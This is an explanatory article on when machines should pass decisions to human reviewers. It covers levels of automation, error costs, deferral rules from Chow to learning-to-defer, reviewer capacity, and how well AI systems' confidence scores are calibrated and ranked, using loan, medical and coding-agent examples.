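# Human oversight of automated decisions when errors are costly and outcomes uncertain

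## What is human oversight of an automated decision?

Human oversight of an automated decision means checking a machine's decision and correcting it if it is wrong. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which polices how EU institutions handle personal data, defines oversight in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene if necessary. An automated decision need not involve artificial intelligence; it can come from a fixed rule, such as one that refuses every applicant below a certain income.

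### Where a person can stand

A bank might use software to estimate the probability that each applicant for a personal loan will fail to repay, and to propose approving or refusing the loan. A loan officer can make each decision, with the software's estimate as one item in the file. Alternatively, the officer can approve or reject each proposal before the bank tells the applicant. The bank can also let the software issue its own decisions while an officer monitors them and stops the ones that look wrong. Or it can have no one check the decisions until the end of the quarter, when an auditor reviews a sample of finished decisions.

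An officer who must make or approve each decision before it takes effect is a *human in the loop*. An officer who watches while the software acts, and can step in, is a *human on the loop*. The *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework*, a voluntary 2020 guide from Singapore's privacy regulator, the Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), calls this second role "over the loop". PDPC's example is satellite navigation, where the device plans the route and the driver can change it on the way. Stepping in is easier for the driver, who holds the wheel throughout, than for an officer who watches several hundred loan decisions an hour and has a few seconds for each. PDPC calls the human *out of the loop* when nobody can override the system, as with an online shop's product suggestions.

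The EDPS considers oversight during operation the most consequential kind, because the operator can still act before the output takes effect. An audit usually comes too late to help the applicants in the sample, but it can reveal a pattern that no single file would show, such as a high refusal rate in one postcode.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) uses four conditions from earlier work by Sterz and colleagues for a person in one of these positions to be effective. The overseer needs the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own conduct (which an exhausted officer lacks) and the intention to do the job properly. A loan officer who sees only a score and an "approve" button has the power but lacks the knowledge.

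### Levels and stages of automation

The usual vocabulary for dividing work between people and computers comes from underwater robotics. In the 1970s, deep-sea work was dangerous for divers and no robot could do it unaided, so the practical course was to let a computer handle short stretches of the job while a person on the surface watched and took over when necessary. Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978) reviewed how people and computers might share control of such vehicles and proposed ten levels of automation. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens's *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (2000) condensed the scale to the form that later writers mostly quote. The table paraphrases this version and applies it to a loan.

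| Level | What the computer does | In the loan office |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The officer reads the application and decides |
| 2 | Offers the full set of options | Software lists every loan the bank could offer |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Software shortlists three offers |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Software recommends a refusal |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Software sends the refusal once the officer clicks |
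| 6 | Allows limited time for a veto, then acts | Software sends the refusal at five o'clock unless the officer stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The refusal appears in the officer's daily report |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | The officer can look the refusal up |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | The officer sees the refusals that the software picks out |
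| 10 | Decides and acts on everything, ignoring the person | No officer has any part in it |

From level 6 up, the person is no longer in the loop. If the officer is away, a refusal waits at level 5 but goes out at level 6. At levels 6 and 7 the officer is still on the loop, which means able to step in. At levels 8 and 9 the officer learns of an error only by asking about the right case or if the software selects that case to report, which is already close to an audit.

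Sheridan wrote in a later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, that the scale was meant to counter the popular notion of the time that a system was either automated or not. It was never meant as a guide for designers, but critics still complained that it gave designers no guidance.

A single number for a whole system also can't show that some stages of its work are more automated than others. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens therefore separated four stages, each with its own level of automation. In the bank, *gathering information* means fetching the credit record and bank statements. *Analysing* it means turning them into a probability of default. *Choosing* means deciding whether to approve or refuse, and *acting* means sending the letter or paying out the money.

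A single system can be close to level 10 at one stage and close to level 1 at another. In one branch, software might fetch the records and compute the probability with no human help, while an officer makes the choice and signs the contract. In another, an officer might interview the applicant, type up the answers and leave the rest to software. Suppose a credit agency has merged the records of two people with the same name, so the applicant's file lists a car in Leeds that the applicant never owned. The interviewing officer would probably have noticed the mistake, but has no authority over the choice. The officer who signs the contract has full authority but can't see the mistake, because it happened at the gathering stage.

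The EDPS describes a similar case in policing. In 2017 Durham Constabulary, an English force, began using a tool that classified suspects as being at low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Officers still chose between custody and rehabilitation, so the decision was formally manual. In practice they frequently followed the tool, so its output determined many of their decisions.

Parasuraman and his co-authors argue that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. They would judge a proposed level of automation first by its effect on human performance, then by how reliable the automation is and how serious a wrong decision or action would be. Jamieson and Skraaning later agreed with Kaber that models of this kind may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and often fail to predict what happens there. Levels and stages are still a good way to describe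 who does what, but experiments and field data are needed to establish how well people then perform.

### What an error costs

The *error cost* of a decision is the harm it does if it is wrong, taking into account how large the harm is, who suffers it, and how hard it is to undo.

A lending system is meant to flag applicants who will not repay, and it can make two kinds of error. A *false alarm* (a false positive, in statistics) is a refusal to someone who would have repaid. A *miss* (a false negative) is a loan to someone who defaults. On a £10,000 loan, a miss can cost the bank most of the money, and it leaves the borrower with a debt and a damaged credit record. A false alarm costs the bank only the profit it would have made, but the applicant may go without the car that a new job requires. A bank that counts only its own losses will accept many false alarms to avoid one miss, though applicants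 would set the balance differently.

Misses are easier to find than false alarms. A default shows up in the bank's accounts, but when the bank mistakenly refuses someone, it never learns that the person would have repaid. Any count of a lender's errors is therefore likely to be more accurate for misses than for false alarms.

Even customers of the same product can disagree about how to balance false positives against false negatives. PDPC reports that Suade Labs, whose software helps financial firms comply with regulation, generally tuned its model to favour false positives, then learned from user research that some customers preferred false negatives. It now keeps a person over the loop to adjust the tuning for each kind of customer.

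When a person should check a decision depends most directly on whether an error can be undone. The bank can reverse a mistaken refusal with a phone call the next morning, if somebody notices and the car is still for sale, but it cannot easily recover money paid to a fraudster. A check afterwards may be enough when an error is expensive but easy to undo, but if nobody can undo it, a check helps only before the decision takes effect.

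### Two kinds of uncertainty

*Uncertainty* is the extent to which the available information doesn't settle which decision is right. A machine often outputs it as a probability, but the same probability can apply to quite different situations.

The software might give two applicants the same 10% chance of default. One is a nurse on a steady salary who closely resembles thousands of earlier borrowers, about a tenth of whom defaulted. Whether the nurse defaults depends on future illness, divorce or redundancy, so no further document would settle it. The other applicant moved to the country last year, works for a start-up and has no local credit record. The software has few comparable cases, so its 10% is closer to a guess. A credit report from abroad or a call to the employer might move the figure to 2% or 30%.

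Statisticians call uncertainty *epistemic* if more information would remove it and *aleatoric* if it would not. Which kind it is depends on what someone could find out in time and without too much effort or expense. If the nurse's hospital has already drawn up a list of redundancies, part of what looked like chance was missing information.

A person can contribute much more in the newcomer's case than in the nurse's, because an officer who telephones the newcomer's employer learns something the software did not have. Rereading the nurse's file adds no new information, so the officer is unlikely to foresee an illness any better than the software. The bank would do more good in the nurse's case by lending a smaller sum or making the loan easy to reschedule. The EDPS gives an example from welfare offices that resembles the newcomer's case, in which an applicant's income records conflict with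 the declared income, or the applicant reports hardship without documents. The EDPS says the system should alert an operator and, when necessary, hand the case over. A caseworker can then ask the applicant for the explanation missing from the file.

### The common claim, and how to test it

Many regulators and companies believe that humans should be more involved when errors would do more harm and outcomes are less certain. PDPC advises organisations to set the degree of human involvement in each use of AI by how severe and how probable the possible harm is. An online shop can recommend food without human involvement, because a poor suggestion does little harm and the customer decides anyway. Suade keeps a human in the loop for the advice itself, because its customers face heavy costs if mistaken advice leads them to break financial rules.

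Canada has made a binding version for its federal departments. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, as it stood in April 2024, officials assign each system one of four impact levels. Effects at level I are typically "reversible and brief", and at level IV "irreversible and perpetual". Decisions may be fully automated at the two lower levels, but a human must make the final decision at the two higher ones. The questionnaire that departments fill in, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, also uses duration and reversibility to help set the level. Singapore's government has since extended the idea to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves. Its January 2026 framework calls for limits on agents' powers and for human accountability "at critical points", as Human Resources Online reported in *New Model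 AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

These schemes only roughly follow the claim behind them. The second axis of PDPC's grid is probability of harm, which is different from uncertainty. A loan with a 95% chance of default has a high probability of harm but little uncertainty, so software can refuse it without human help. The Canadian levels apply to a whole system, so a simple application and a confusing one are treated the same way. Oversight also depends on what is feasible. PDPC notes that a human in the loop would be unworkable in high-speed trading and impractical in driverless vehicles, although errors in both can be very costly.

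Human oversight rests on the assumption that a person will do better than the machine on the cases people find alarming or unclear. When a machine should hand a case to a person depends on whether the person would do better, and a legal duty of review does not ensure that they would. The EDPS warns that simply adding a human does not ensure better outcomes and is unlikely on its own to prevent harmful ones.

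Two measures test the claim. The first is the number of wrong decisions that take effect after any review, with costly errors counting more. A right answer that a reviewer overturns also counts as an error. The second is how much human time it takes to keep those errors to a given level.

A hypothetical example shows why both are necessary. A bank handles 10,000 applications a month, and its software gets 400 of them wrong. Officers who spend six minutes on every application use 1,000 hours. If they catch half of the errors and add none, 200 remain. Now suppose they review only the 2,000 most doubtful applications, which contain 250 of the errors, and spend twelve minutes on each. This takes 400 hours. If they catch four in five of those errors and again add none, 200 still remain overall, so the bank has saved 600 hours without losing accuracy. If they catch only three in five, 250 remain,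 so the bank saves the same 600 hours but makes 50 more wrong decisions.

Reviewers do not always spend their time where the errors are. Faas and colleagues gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check an AI model's grades for 82 answers, which is under 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every grade and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier looking for undeserved points where they understood the AI to be weak, or making sure that borderline answers were graded fairly. They also liked to concentrate on tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade, although these qualities are a poor guide to where the AI has made mistakes.

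## When should a machine pass a decision to a person?

A machine should pass a decision to a person when the errors this prevents would cost more than the person's time. Passing a case on instead of deciding it is called *deferral*. Whether deferral is worthwhile depends on four quantities, one of which is the cost of an error.

### The expected-cost rule

Suppose a bank's software has decided a loan application. The bank can let that decision stand or pay an officer to decide the case from scratch. The software is wrong with probability *p* and the officer with probability *h*. A wrong decision costs *L*, whoever makes it, and the officer's time costs *r*.

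If the software's decision stands, the bank loses *pL* on average. If the officer decides, the bank loses *hL* on average, because officers make mistakes too, and it also pays *r* for the officer's time. Review is the cheaper course when *hL* + *r* is less than *pL*, which is the same as

*p* − *h* > *r*/*L*

The left side is the accuracy the officer adds, and the right side is the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error.

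Suppose the software errs on 4% of cases like this one, the officer errs on 1%, and a review costs £5. If a wrong decision costs £100, the software's mistakes cost an average of £4 a case. Review would cost £6, with £1 for the officer's mistakes and £5 for the time, so the bank should automate. If a wrong decision costs £1,000, the software's mistakes cost £40 a case and review costs £15 (£10 for mistakes and £5 for time), so the bank should review. The two options cost the same when a wrong decision costs about £167.

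If the officer instead errs on 5% of these cases, review costs £55 against the software's £40 when an error costs £1,000, and £505 against £400 when an error costs £10,000. Review loses the bank money whatever an error costs, and the loss grows as that cost rises. A higher error cost justifies review only where the person is more accurate than the machine. The impact levels in Canada's directive on automated decisions take account of *L* but not *p* − *h*.

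Both probabilities should be for the individual case, or for a narrow group of similar cases, because an average over all applications can mislead. The nurse and the newcomer in the earlier example each had a 10% chance of default, so if the software approves both loans, *p* is 10% for each. Rereading the nurse's file leaves *h* at 10%, so the review isn't worth £5 however much an error costs. If a £5 phone call to the newcomer's employer lowers *h* to 4%, the call is worth making when an error costs more than about £83.

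### Chow's rule

Research on machines that pass on some of their cases mostly starts from a simpler rule, which Chow published in 1970. It determines when a *classifier*, a program that assigns each case to a category, should decline to answer. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2021) gives the rule's modern form. A wrong answer carries a penalty of 1, a right answer carries none, and declining carries a fixed penalty *c*. The classifier should decline whenever the probability of its most likely answer is 1 − *c* or less.

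Chow's condition is the expected-cost rule with *h* = 0, so it subtracts nothing for the reviewer's own mistakes. Dividing every cost by *L* makes an error cost 1 and a review cost *r*/*L*, which replaces *c*. The classifier's chance of being wrong, *p*, is 1 minus the probability of its most likely answer. Chow's condition then becomes *p* ≥ *r*/*L*.

When there are only two possible answers, the rule produces a *review zone*, a range of predicted probabilities in which the case goes to a person. If *c* is 0.2, the classifier outputs yes when the predicted probability of yes is above 80%, outputs no when it is below 20%, and sends everything in between to a person. The zone disappears if *c* is more than 0.5, because the more likely of two answers has at least a 50% chance of being right.

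Charoenphakdee and colleagues point out that the classifier doesn't need an exact probability, because the answer is yes whether the true figure is 88% or 96%. They therefore train one classifier to output yes only when the probability is above 80%, and another to output yes only when it is above 20%. If the two outputs differ, the case goes to a person.

### When the two errors cost different amounts

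So far both kinds of error have cost the same. Suppose instead that a false alarm (refusing someone who would have repaid) costs 1 unit and a miss (approving a loan that ends in default) costs 50. A review costs 0.5, and the reviewer is always right. If *q* is the probability that the applicant will default, approving costs 50*q* on average, refusing costs 1 − *q* on average, and reviewing always costs 0.5.

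| Chance of default | Approve | Refuse | Review | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.25 | 0.995 | 0.5 | Approve |
| 5% | 2.5 | 0.95 | 0.5 | Review |
| 60% | 30 | 0.4 | 0.5 | Refuse |

Review is cheaper than approval when 50*q* exceeds 0.5, which means the chance of default, *q*, is above 1%. It is cheaper than refusal when 1 − *q* exceeds 0.5, which means *q* is below 50%. Review is therefore the cheapest option when the chance of default is between 1% and 50%. If the cost of a miss doubles to 100, the lower limit drops to 0.5%, but the upper limit stays at 50% because it depends only on the costs of a review and a false alarm.

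With no reviewer available, the bank should refuse anyone whose chance of default is above 1 in 51, or about 2%. Most of the review zone lies above that point. Without review, the software would refuse an applicant with a 20% chance of default, so the officer's job at that level is to identify applicants who would repay. Review catches defaults that the software would have let through only when the applicant's chance of default is between 1% and 2%.

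Doctors have used the same reasoning for decades. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease. The doctor should withhold treatment if the probability is below the lower threshold and treat without testing if it is above the upper one. A test is worth its risks only between the two thresholds, where its result can change the doctor's decision.

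Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* applied two thresholds to office software. Its program, LookOut, estimated from an email how likely the user was to want to schedule a meeting. It did nothing at low probabilities, asked the user at intermediate ones, and opened the calendar and filled in the appointment at high ones. The thresholds could shift with the situation. An unwanted calendar window does more harm when the user is absorbed in another task, so the software should require a higher probability before it acts. The threshold for acting is lower when the user is in a hurry, because failing to help then does more harm.

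A reviewer's mistakes can greatly narrow the zone in which review is worthwhile. Suppose the loan officer misses a fifth of the applicants who will default and wrongly refuses 5% of those who would repay. For an applicant with a 10% chance of default, refusing outright still costs 0.9, but review now costs about 1.5, mostly because of defaulters the officer lets through. The zone shrinks from between 1% and 50% to between about 1.4% and 4.1%. Doubling the cost of a miss then moves both edges down, to about 0.7% and 2.1%. An applicant with a 3% chance of default was worth reviewing before that increase, but the bank now does better to let the software refuse, because the officer's occasional misses have become too expensive.

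### Learning to defer

Chow's rule uses only the machine's own uncertainty. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) shows why that isn't enough, using the example of a program that detects melanoma. The program may be poor at recognising the kind that lacks pigment, so under Chow's rule it passes those patients to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at recognising that kind, the patient is better off with the program's uncertain answer. Where the doctor knows an illness well, the program should pass the doctor even those cases it is fairly confident about.

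Madras and colleagues proposed an alternative, *learning to defer*, which trains the program on past cases together with the right answers and the decisions that people made. The program produces an answer for each case and either keeps the case or passes it to a person. The training penalty depends on the program's error if it keeps the case and on the person's error if it passes the case on. Training reduces the total penalty, so passing a case on helps only if the person would have done better than the program. Madras and colleagues proved that when the person's expected error is the same on every case, this penalty is equivalent to one that adds a fixed amount for each deferral, as in Chow's rule.

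A program can learn when to pass a decision to a person without seeing everything the person sees. A doctor may run extra tests whose results never reach the program, but the record of the doctor's decisions still shows which kinds of case those tests help with. Madras and colleagues could not easily obtain real decisions, so they tested the idea on partly synthetic data with simulated decision-makers, some accurate, some biased and some inconsistent. Learning to defer improved accuracy or fairness with each kind.

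In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) turned the idea into a training method that later researchers treat as standard. They proved that, if consulting the person carries no penalty, the program should pass a case to the person when the person is at least as likely to be right as the program's best answer. This is the expected-cost rule with *r* = 0. Their framework also lets a designer add a penalty for consulting the person.

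One method treats "defer" as one more possible answer. A loan program would have three scores, for "will repay", "will default" and "defer". For each example, training raises the score of the right answer, and also raises the score of "defer" if the loan officer got that example right. With enough data and a flexible enough program, the scores for "will repay" and "will default" become proportional to the probability that each is right, and the score for "defer" to the probability that the officer is right. If an applicant has a 70% chance of repaying and a 30% chance of defaulting, and officers judge such applicants correctly 80% of the time, the scores are in the ratio 70 to 30 to 80. "Defer" has the highest score, so the case goes to an officer.

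Mozannar and Sontag show that training the classifier first, then comparing its accuracy with a separate estimate of the person's, can go wrong when the classifier is too simple to fit all the data. In their example, the cases fall into two groups. A human expert judges the larger group perfectly, and the classifier can only draw a straight line between the categories. A classifier trained alone tries to fit both groups and may fail to separate the categories in either, but one trained together with the rule for deferring can leave the larger group to the expert and fit the smaller one well. *Differentiable Learning Under Triage* (Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2021) proves a related result, that the best model for full automation is often not the best one once people take some of the cases.

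Joint training makes the program worst, by design, on the cases it expects to pass on, as Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) note in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*. If the reviewers are on leave, the program has to decide those cases itself. Alves and colleagues therefore train the classifier on all cases and model the reviewers separately. This is probably the safer choice for a bank whose fraud team goes home at six, even if it is somewhat less accurate while the team is at work.

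Work from 2026 also considers which person should decide and what information that person should have. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that chooses both an expert and a piece of extra information to buy for that expert, each with its own fee. The program finds the option with the lowest expected total cost for each expert, including buying nothing, and then compares the experts. Information is worth buying when it reduces the expected cost of that expert's errors by more than its fee. An officer who would be a poor choice with the file alone may be the best choice with a foreign credit report, while the same report may do little for a colleague. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) covers programs that learn during use, when the available experts can change. In one test, on small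 photographs labelled by real people, the researchers added errors so that each of three simulated experts was strong on different categories. The program learned to send pictures to the more suitable expert, and the experts it consulted were right much more often than experts picked at random.

### When there are too few reviewers

The expected-cost rule can send officers more cases than they have time to review. The bank then has to rank the cases, and it should do so by each review's expected saving, (*p* − *h*)*L*, divided by the time the review takes. Ranking them by how likely the software is to be wrong can waste much of the officers' time. In this made-up example an officer has 45 minutes left in the day.

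| Case | Software's error, *p* | Officer's error, *h* | Error cost, *L* | Expected saving | Minutes | Saving per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 28% | £1,000 | £20 | 10 | £2 |
| B | 10% | 2% | £1,000 | £80 | 10 | £8 |
| C | 4% | 1% | £5,000 | £150 | 30 | £5 |
| D | 20% | 5% | £200 | £30 | 5 | £6 |

An officer who starts with the software's most doubtful cases will review A, D and B, which saves £130 but leaves too little time for C. Ranking the cases by saving per minute puts B, D and C first. Reviewing those three takes exactly the 45 minutes available and saves £260. The software is most likely to be wrong on case A, but A comes last because the officer finds it nearly as hard.

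Okati and colleagues proved the general result for cases that take equal time to review. If people can review only a fixed share of the cases, the best policy is to send them the ones where the machine's expected error exceeds the person's by the most. The cut-off for this difference rises until the number of cases fits the limit. A shortage of reviewers therefore has the same effect as an increase in *r*, because an hour of an officer's time now costs the bank the wages plus whatever that hour could have saved on other cases.

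Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, measured how well such a division of work could detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, from photographs of the retina. Doctors working alone were wrong about 5.5% of the time and the algorithm about 4%. Dividing the images between them in the best way reduced the error to about 3.5%. Part of the gain came from giving doctors the few images on which the algorithm did unusually badly. The rest came from using the doctors' freed time to have several of them look at each remaining image, so the 3.5% doesn't describe one doctor working with one algorithm.

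The algorithm made no errors on roughly 40% of the images. Raghu and colleagues also considered a planner who counts a machine's error as many times worse than a doctor's. Even this planner should leave those images to the algorithm, since it made no errors there to count, and have the doctors spend their time on the others.

With several reviewers, the bank must also decide who gets which case. If one analyst is better than the rest, a rule that looks at each case separately sends that analyst the whole queue. Alves and colleagues' system avoids this by assigning all the cases together. It estimates the probability of fraud in each case and how likely each analyst is to judge the case correctly, then finds the assignment with the lowest expected cost within each analyst's workload limit. It can learn from ordinary records in which only one analyst judged each case. In fraud-detection tests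 with teams of nine simulated analysts, it reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4% compared with other methods, though real analysts may be less predictable.

### Repeated decisions

The cases so far have been independent of each other, but an AI agent that writes software takes many steps in a row, and an early mistake can lead to later ones. If it misreads a failing test, it may edit the wrong file, and the results of that edit then mislead it further. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) models when a person should take over from such an agent and when they should hand control back.

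The paper first tests whether past incidents help to predict new ones. In logs from a coding agent, a model that took account of earlier incidents made better predictions than one that didn't, on 78 sessions not used to fit either model. A second set of 950 agent runs gave the same result. The 78 sessions contained only 52 incidents, and the paper describes the analysis as exploratory.

In the model, a project runs for a fixed time. Either a person directs the work with the AI's help and chooses how much effort to spend on checking, or the AI works almost unsupervised, which is cheaper. Incidents occur at a steady background rate, and each one temporarily raises the rate of further incidents. Human checking reduces this increase. Under the model's standard settings, each unchecked incident directly triggers an average of 0.5 further incidents. Counting the incidents that those trigger in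 turn, one incident becomes about two in the long run. In the simple rule, this is roughly like doubling *L*, which halves the accuracy advantage a person needs for review to be worthwhile.

The authors then trained a program, in simulation, to choose when to switch control between the AI and the person. It scored better than leaving either in control throughout, on a measure that combines the project's quality with its risks and costs. They retrained the program under different conditions and recorded the share of time the person was in control.

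| Condition | Human time if the AI starts | Human time if the person starts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 46.4% | 58.4% |
| After-effects half as strong | 0.9% | 5.3% |
| After-effects 1.5 times as strong | 73.6% | 98.1% |
| Human control 25% cheaper | 76.0% | 99.6% |
| Human control 25% dearer | 13.7% | 19.1% |
| Switching fee halved | 45.4% | 58.1% |
| Switching fee doubled | 43.0% | 82.5% |

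The person spends more time in control when incidents cluster. A recent run of incidents can justify continued checking even after the project looks healthy again, because the risk of another incident is still elevated. A long period without incidents is a reason to return control to the machine.

When the AI starts, the share of time under human control falls from 76.0% to 13.7% as the fixed cost of that control rises from 25% below the standard setting to 25% above it. The person checks harder in the time that remains, but not enough to make up for the lost time. Incidents rise from about 5.1 to 6.2 per run, and the share of runs with three or more incidents close together rises from 37% to 57%.

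A higher switching fee makes whoever starts the job more likely to keep it, so human time falls slightly when the AI starts and rises sharply when the person does. An organisation that finds handovers expensive should therefore choose carefully who starts.

These figures show how a sensible policy responds to the authors' assumptions, but not whether human control prevents incidents, because that effect is built into the simulation. In the model, checking doesn't change the background rate of incidents, which averages 4.8 per run, so even perfect supervision could have prevented only about 1.4 of the 6.2. The authors also assume that the supervisor notices each incident at once. They say steady supervision may be more valuable when there are delays, because incidents could build up before anyone stepped in. The model also leaves out emergencies that need an immediate override.

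### What the rule takes for granted

The calculations so far treat *p* and *h* as known, but a program has to estimate *p*. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when those estimates contain errors.

The reviewer's error rate is often harder to estimate than the machine's. Raghu and colleagues could take a rough measure of the algorithm's uncertainty straight from its output, but they had to build a separate predictor for the doctors. An organisation could grade a sample of each reviewer's decisions, but a small sample provides little information. An officer who errs on 4% of cases is no improvement on software with the same error rate, yet has about a 13% chance of getting all 50 cases right in a graded sample. Experts may also disagree. Okati and colleagues show that using the experts' average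 answer in place of their separate judgements gives a biased estimate of human error, because the average may be close to the truth on a case that many individual experts get wrong.

Reviewers also tire, gain experience or leave, so a rule based on last year's records may send cases to the wrong people. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) lists missing human judgements, changes in expert behaviour and limited availability among the things its analysis leaves out. Researchers have begun to work on these problems, for example in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026). The system in *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) learns while in use from reviewers with limited capacity, but it gets their feedback only after a delay and only on the cases it passes to them.

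The costs are uncertain too, and nobody can reliably estimate the cost of a rare disaster. In the lending example, a miss cost of 50 puts the lower edge of the review zone at 1%, and a miss cost of 500 would put it at 0.1%. If most applicants have a low predicted chance of default, officers could see a small part of the caseload or most of it, depending on the guessed miss cost.

Finally, the rule assumes that *h* stays the same when the reviewer sees the machine's answer. Raghu and colleagues note that advice may change human error in ways that are hard to predict. A reviewer may make fewer mistakes by using the advice well, but adds nothing by simply copying it. In the first example, where an error cost £1,000, review saved £25 a case. If the officer copied the software's answer in nine cases out of ten, regardless of whether it was right, the combined error rate would be 3.7% and review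 would lose £2 a case.

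## Can a machine tell when it is likely to be wrong?

A machine's confidence often helps identify which of its answers are wrong. But it tends to be too high when AI agents judge their own work, and on unfamiliar inputs it can be as high for wrong answers as for right ones. This matters because the expected-cost rule for deferral depends on *p*, the chance that the machine is wrong, and the machine's confidence is often the only basis for estimating *p* when the decision is due.

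### Calibration

A system is well *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that claims made with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. A single case can't show this, so testers group many answers by confidence and count how many in each group were right, as in this made-up record of 1,000 loan decisions.

| Stated confidence | Decisions | Right | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
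| 60% | 200 | 140 | 70% |
| 80% | 300 | 240 | 80% |
| 90% | 500 | 400 | 80% |

The software is underconfident at 60%, well calibrated at 80% and overconfident at 90%. The usual summary is the *expected calibration error*, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the size of each group. Here it is 7 percentage points, or 0.07.

Overconfident software can lead the bank to automate decisions it should review. Suppose a wrong decision costs £40, a review costs £5 and the officer is always right. Review is then worthwhile when *p*, the chance of error, is above 12.5%. Where the software is 90% confident, the implied *p* is 10%, so the bank lets those decisions stand. Their true error rate is 20%, so they cost the bank £8 each on average, when review would have cost £5.

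With enough past cases, the bank can correct the figures by treating every 90% as 80%, which is called *recalibration*. This works on average, but the figures for some groups of cases can still be badly calibrated. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), a model that classified spoken-style commands in Portuguese had a calibration error of 0.045 overall and 0.312 on commands about dates and times. The measure somewhat overstates the error in small groups, which accounts for part of the difference.

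### Ranking cases by risk

A well-calibrated system can't necessarily pick out its own mistakes. Imagine two perfectly calibrated programs that each decide 1,000 applications and get 900 right. The first gives 90% confidence every time, so its confidence doesn't help identify which decisions are wrong. The second gives 95% confidence on 800 applications, where it gets 760 right, and 70% on the other 200, where it gets 140 right.

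Suppose officers have time to review 200 applications. The first program is equally confident about every application, so officers can only choose at random, and their 200 will contain about 20 of its 100 errors. The 200 applications on which the second program is less confident contain 60 errors. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) describes constant confidence like the first program's as a way to "cheat" calibration. Real systems can have a similar problem. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found datasets on which an AI model was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones.

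Researchers measure ranking with a score called AUROC. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) defines it as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The first program scores 0.5 and the second about 0.72.

A program can also rank applications well when its percentages are wrong. If the second program gave 99% and 98% instead of 95% and 70%, officers would still pick the right 200 applications. So ranking is enough when the number of reviews is fixed and every error costs the same. When error costs vary, the bank also needs accurate probabilities to work out how much each review would save.

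### How much review a better ranking saves

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, measured how much human work can be saved by ranking verdicts by confidence. They gave 16 AI systems 750 questions about hospital records, such as whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave a verdict and a confidence score. The researchers used half the cases to choose a confidence cut-off for each system, with verdicts below it going to a clinician, and the other half to check that the final verdicts met a reliability target. They assumed that clinicians would be right 90% of the time.

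Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. To qualify at a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases, while Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%. They differed mainly in ranking, where GPT-5.4 scored 0.601 and Sonnet 5 scored 0.681. Accuracy and ranking were essentially uncorrelated across all 16 systems, so readers could not have told from accuracy scores alone which systems needed less supervision.

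No clinician reviewed these cases, and the size of the saving depends on how good the reviewers are. Chatrath and colleagues repeated the calculation with other assumptions.

| Assumed accuracy of reviewers | Review needed, GPT-5.4 | Review needed, Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 68.8% | 41.6% |
| 85% | 49.9% | 29.6% |
| 90% | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| 95% | 29.3% | 25.6% |
| 100% | 27.2% | 25.6% |

The two systems need nearly the same amount of review if the reviewers are perfect. A perfect reviewer never overturns a correct verdict, so reviewing one wastes only time. A reviewer who is right 80% of the time will overturn some correct verdicts, so it is more important to send the cases the AI is most likely to get wrong.

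The share of cases needing review also depends on how many different confidence values a system uses. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five, and the only cut-off that met the requirement sent every case to a clinician. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence scores ranked its answers better. Yet 61.9% of Qwen's cases needed review, compared with 33.9% of MiniMax's, because Qwen's nearest usable cut-off far overshot the reliability target. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 also overshot the target, with estimated reliabilities of about 83% and 86%, partly because the method adds a safety margin. Chatrath and colleagues therefore recommend comparing systems over a range of targets.

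### Confidence in language models

The simplest way to get a confidence figure from a language model is to ask for one. Developers can also read the probabilities the model computes for the text of its answer, or ask the same question several times and see how often the answers agree.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models for a confidence figure with each answer to 200 multiple-choice questions. Some questions required calculation. Others were almost impossible to answer, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The researchers used the *Brier score*, which takes the gap between confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), squares it and averages over all the questions. Lower is better. Guessing among four options and always giving 25% scores 0.1875. A model that is right 80% of the time but always gives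 100% scores 0.2, which is worse than honest guessing.

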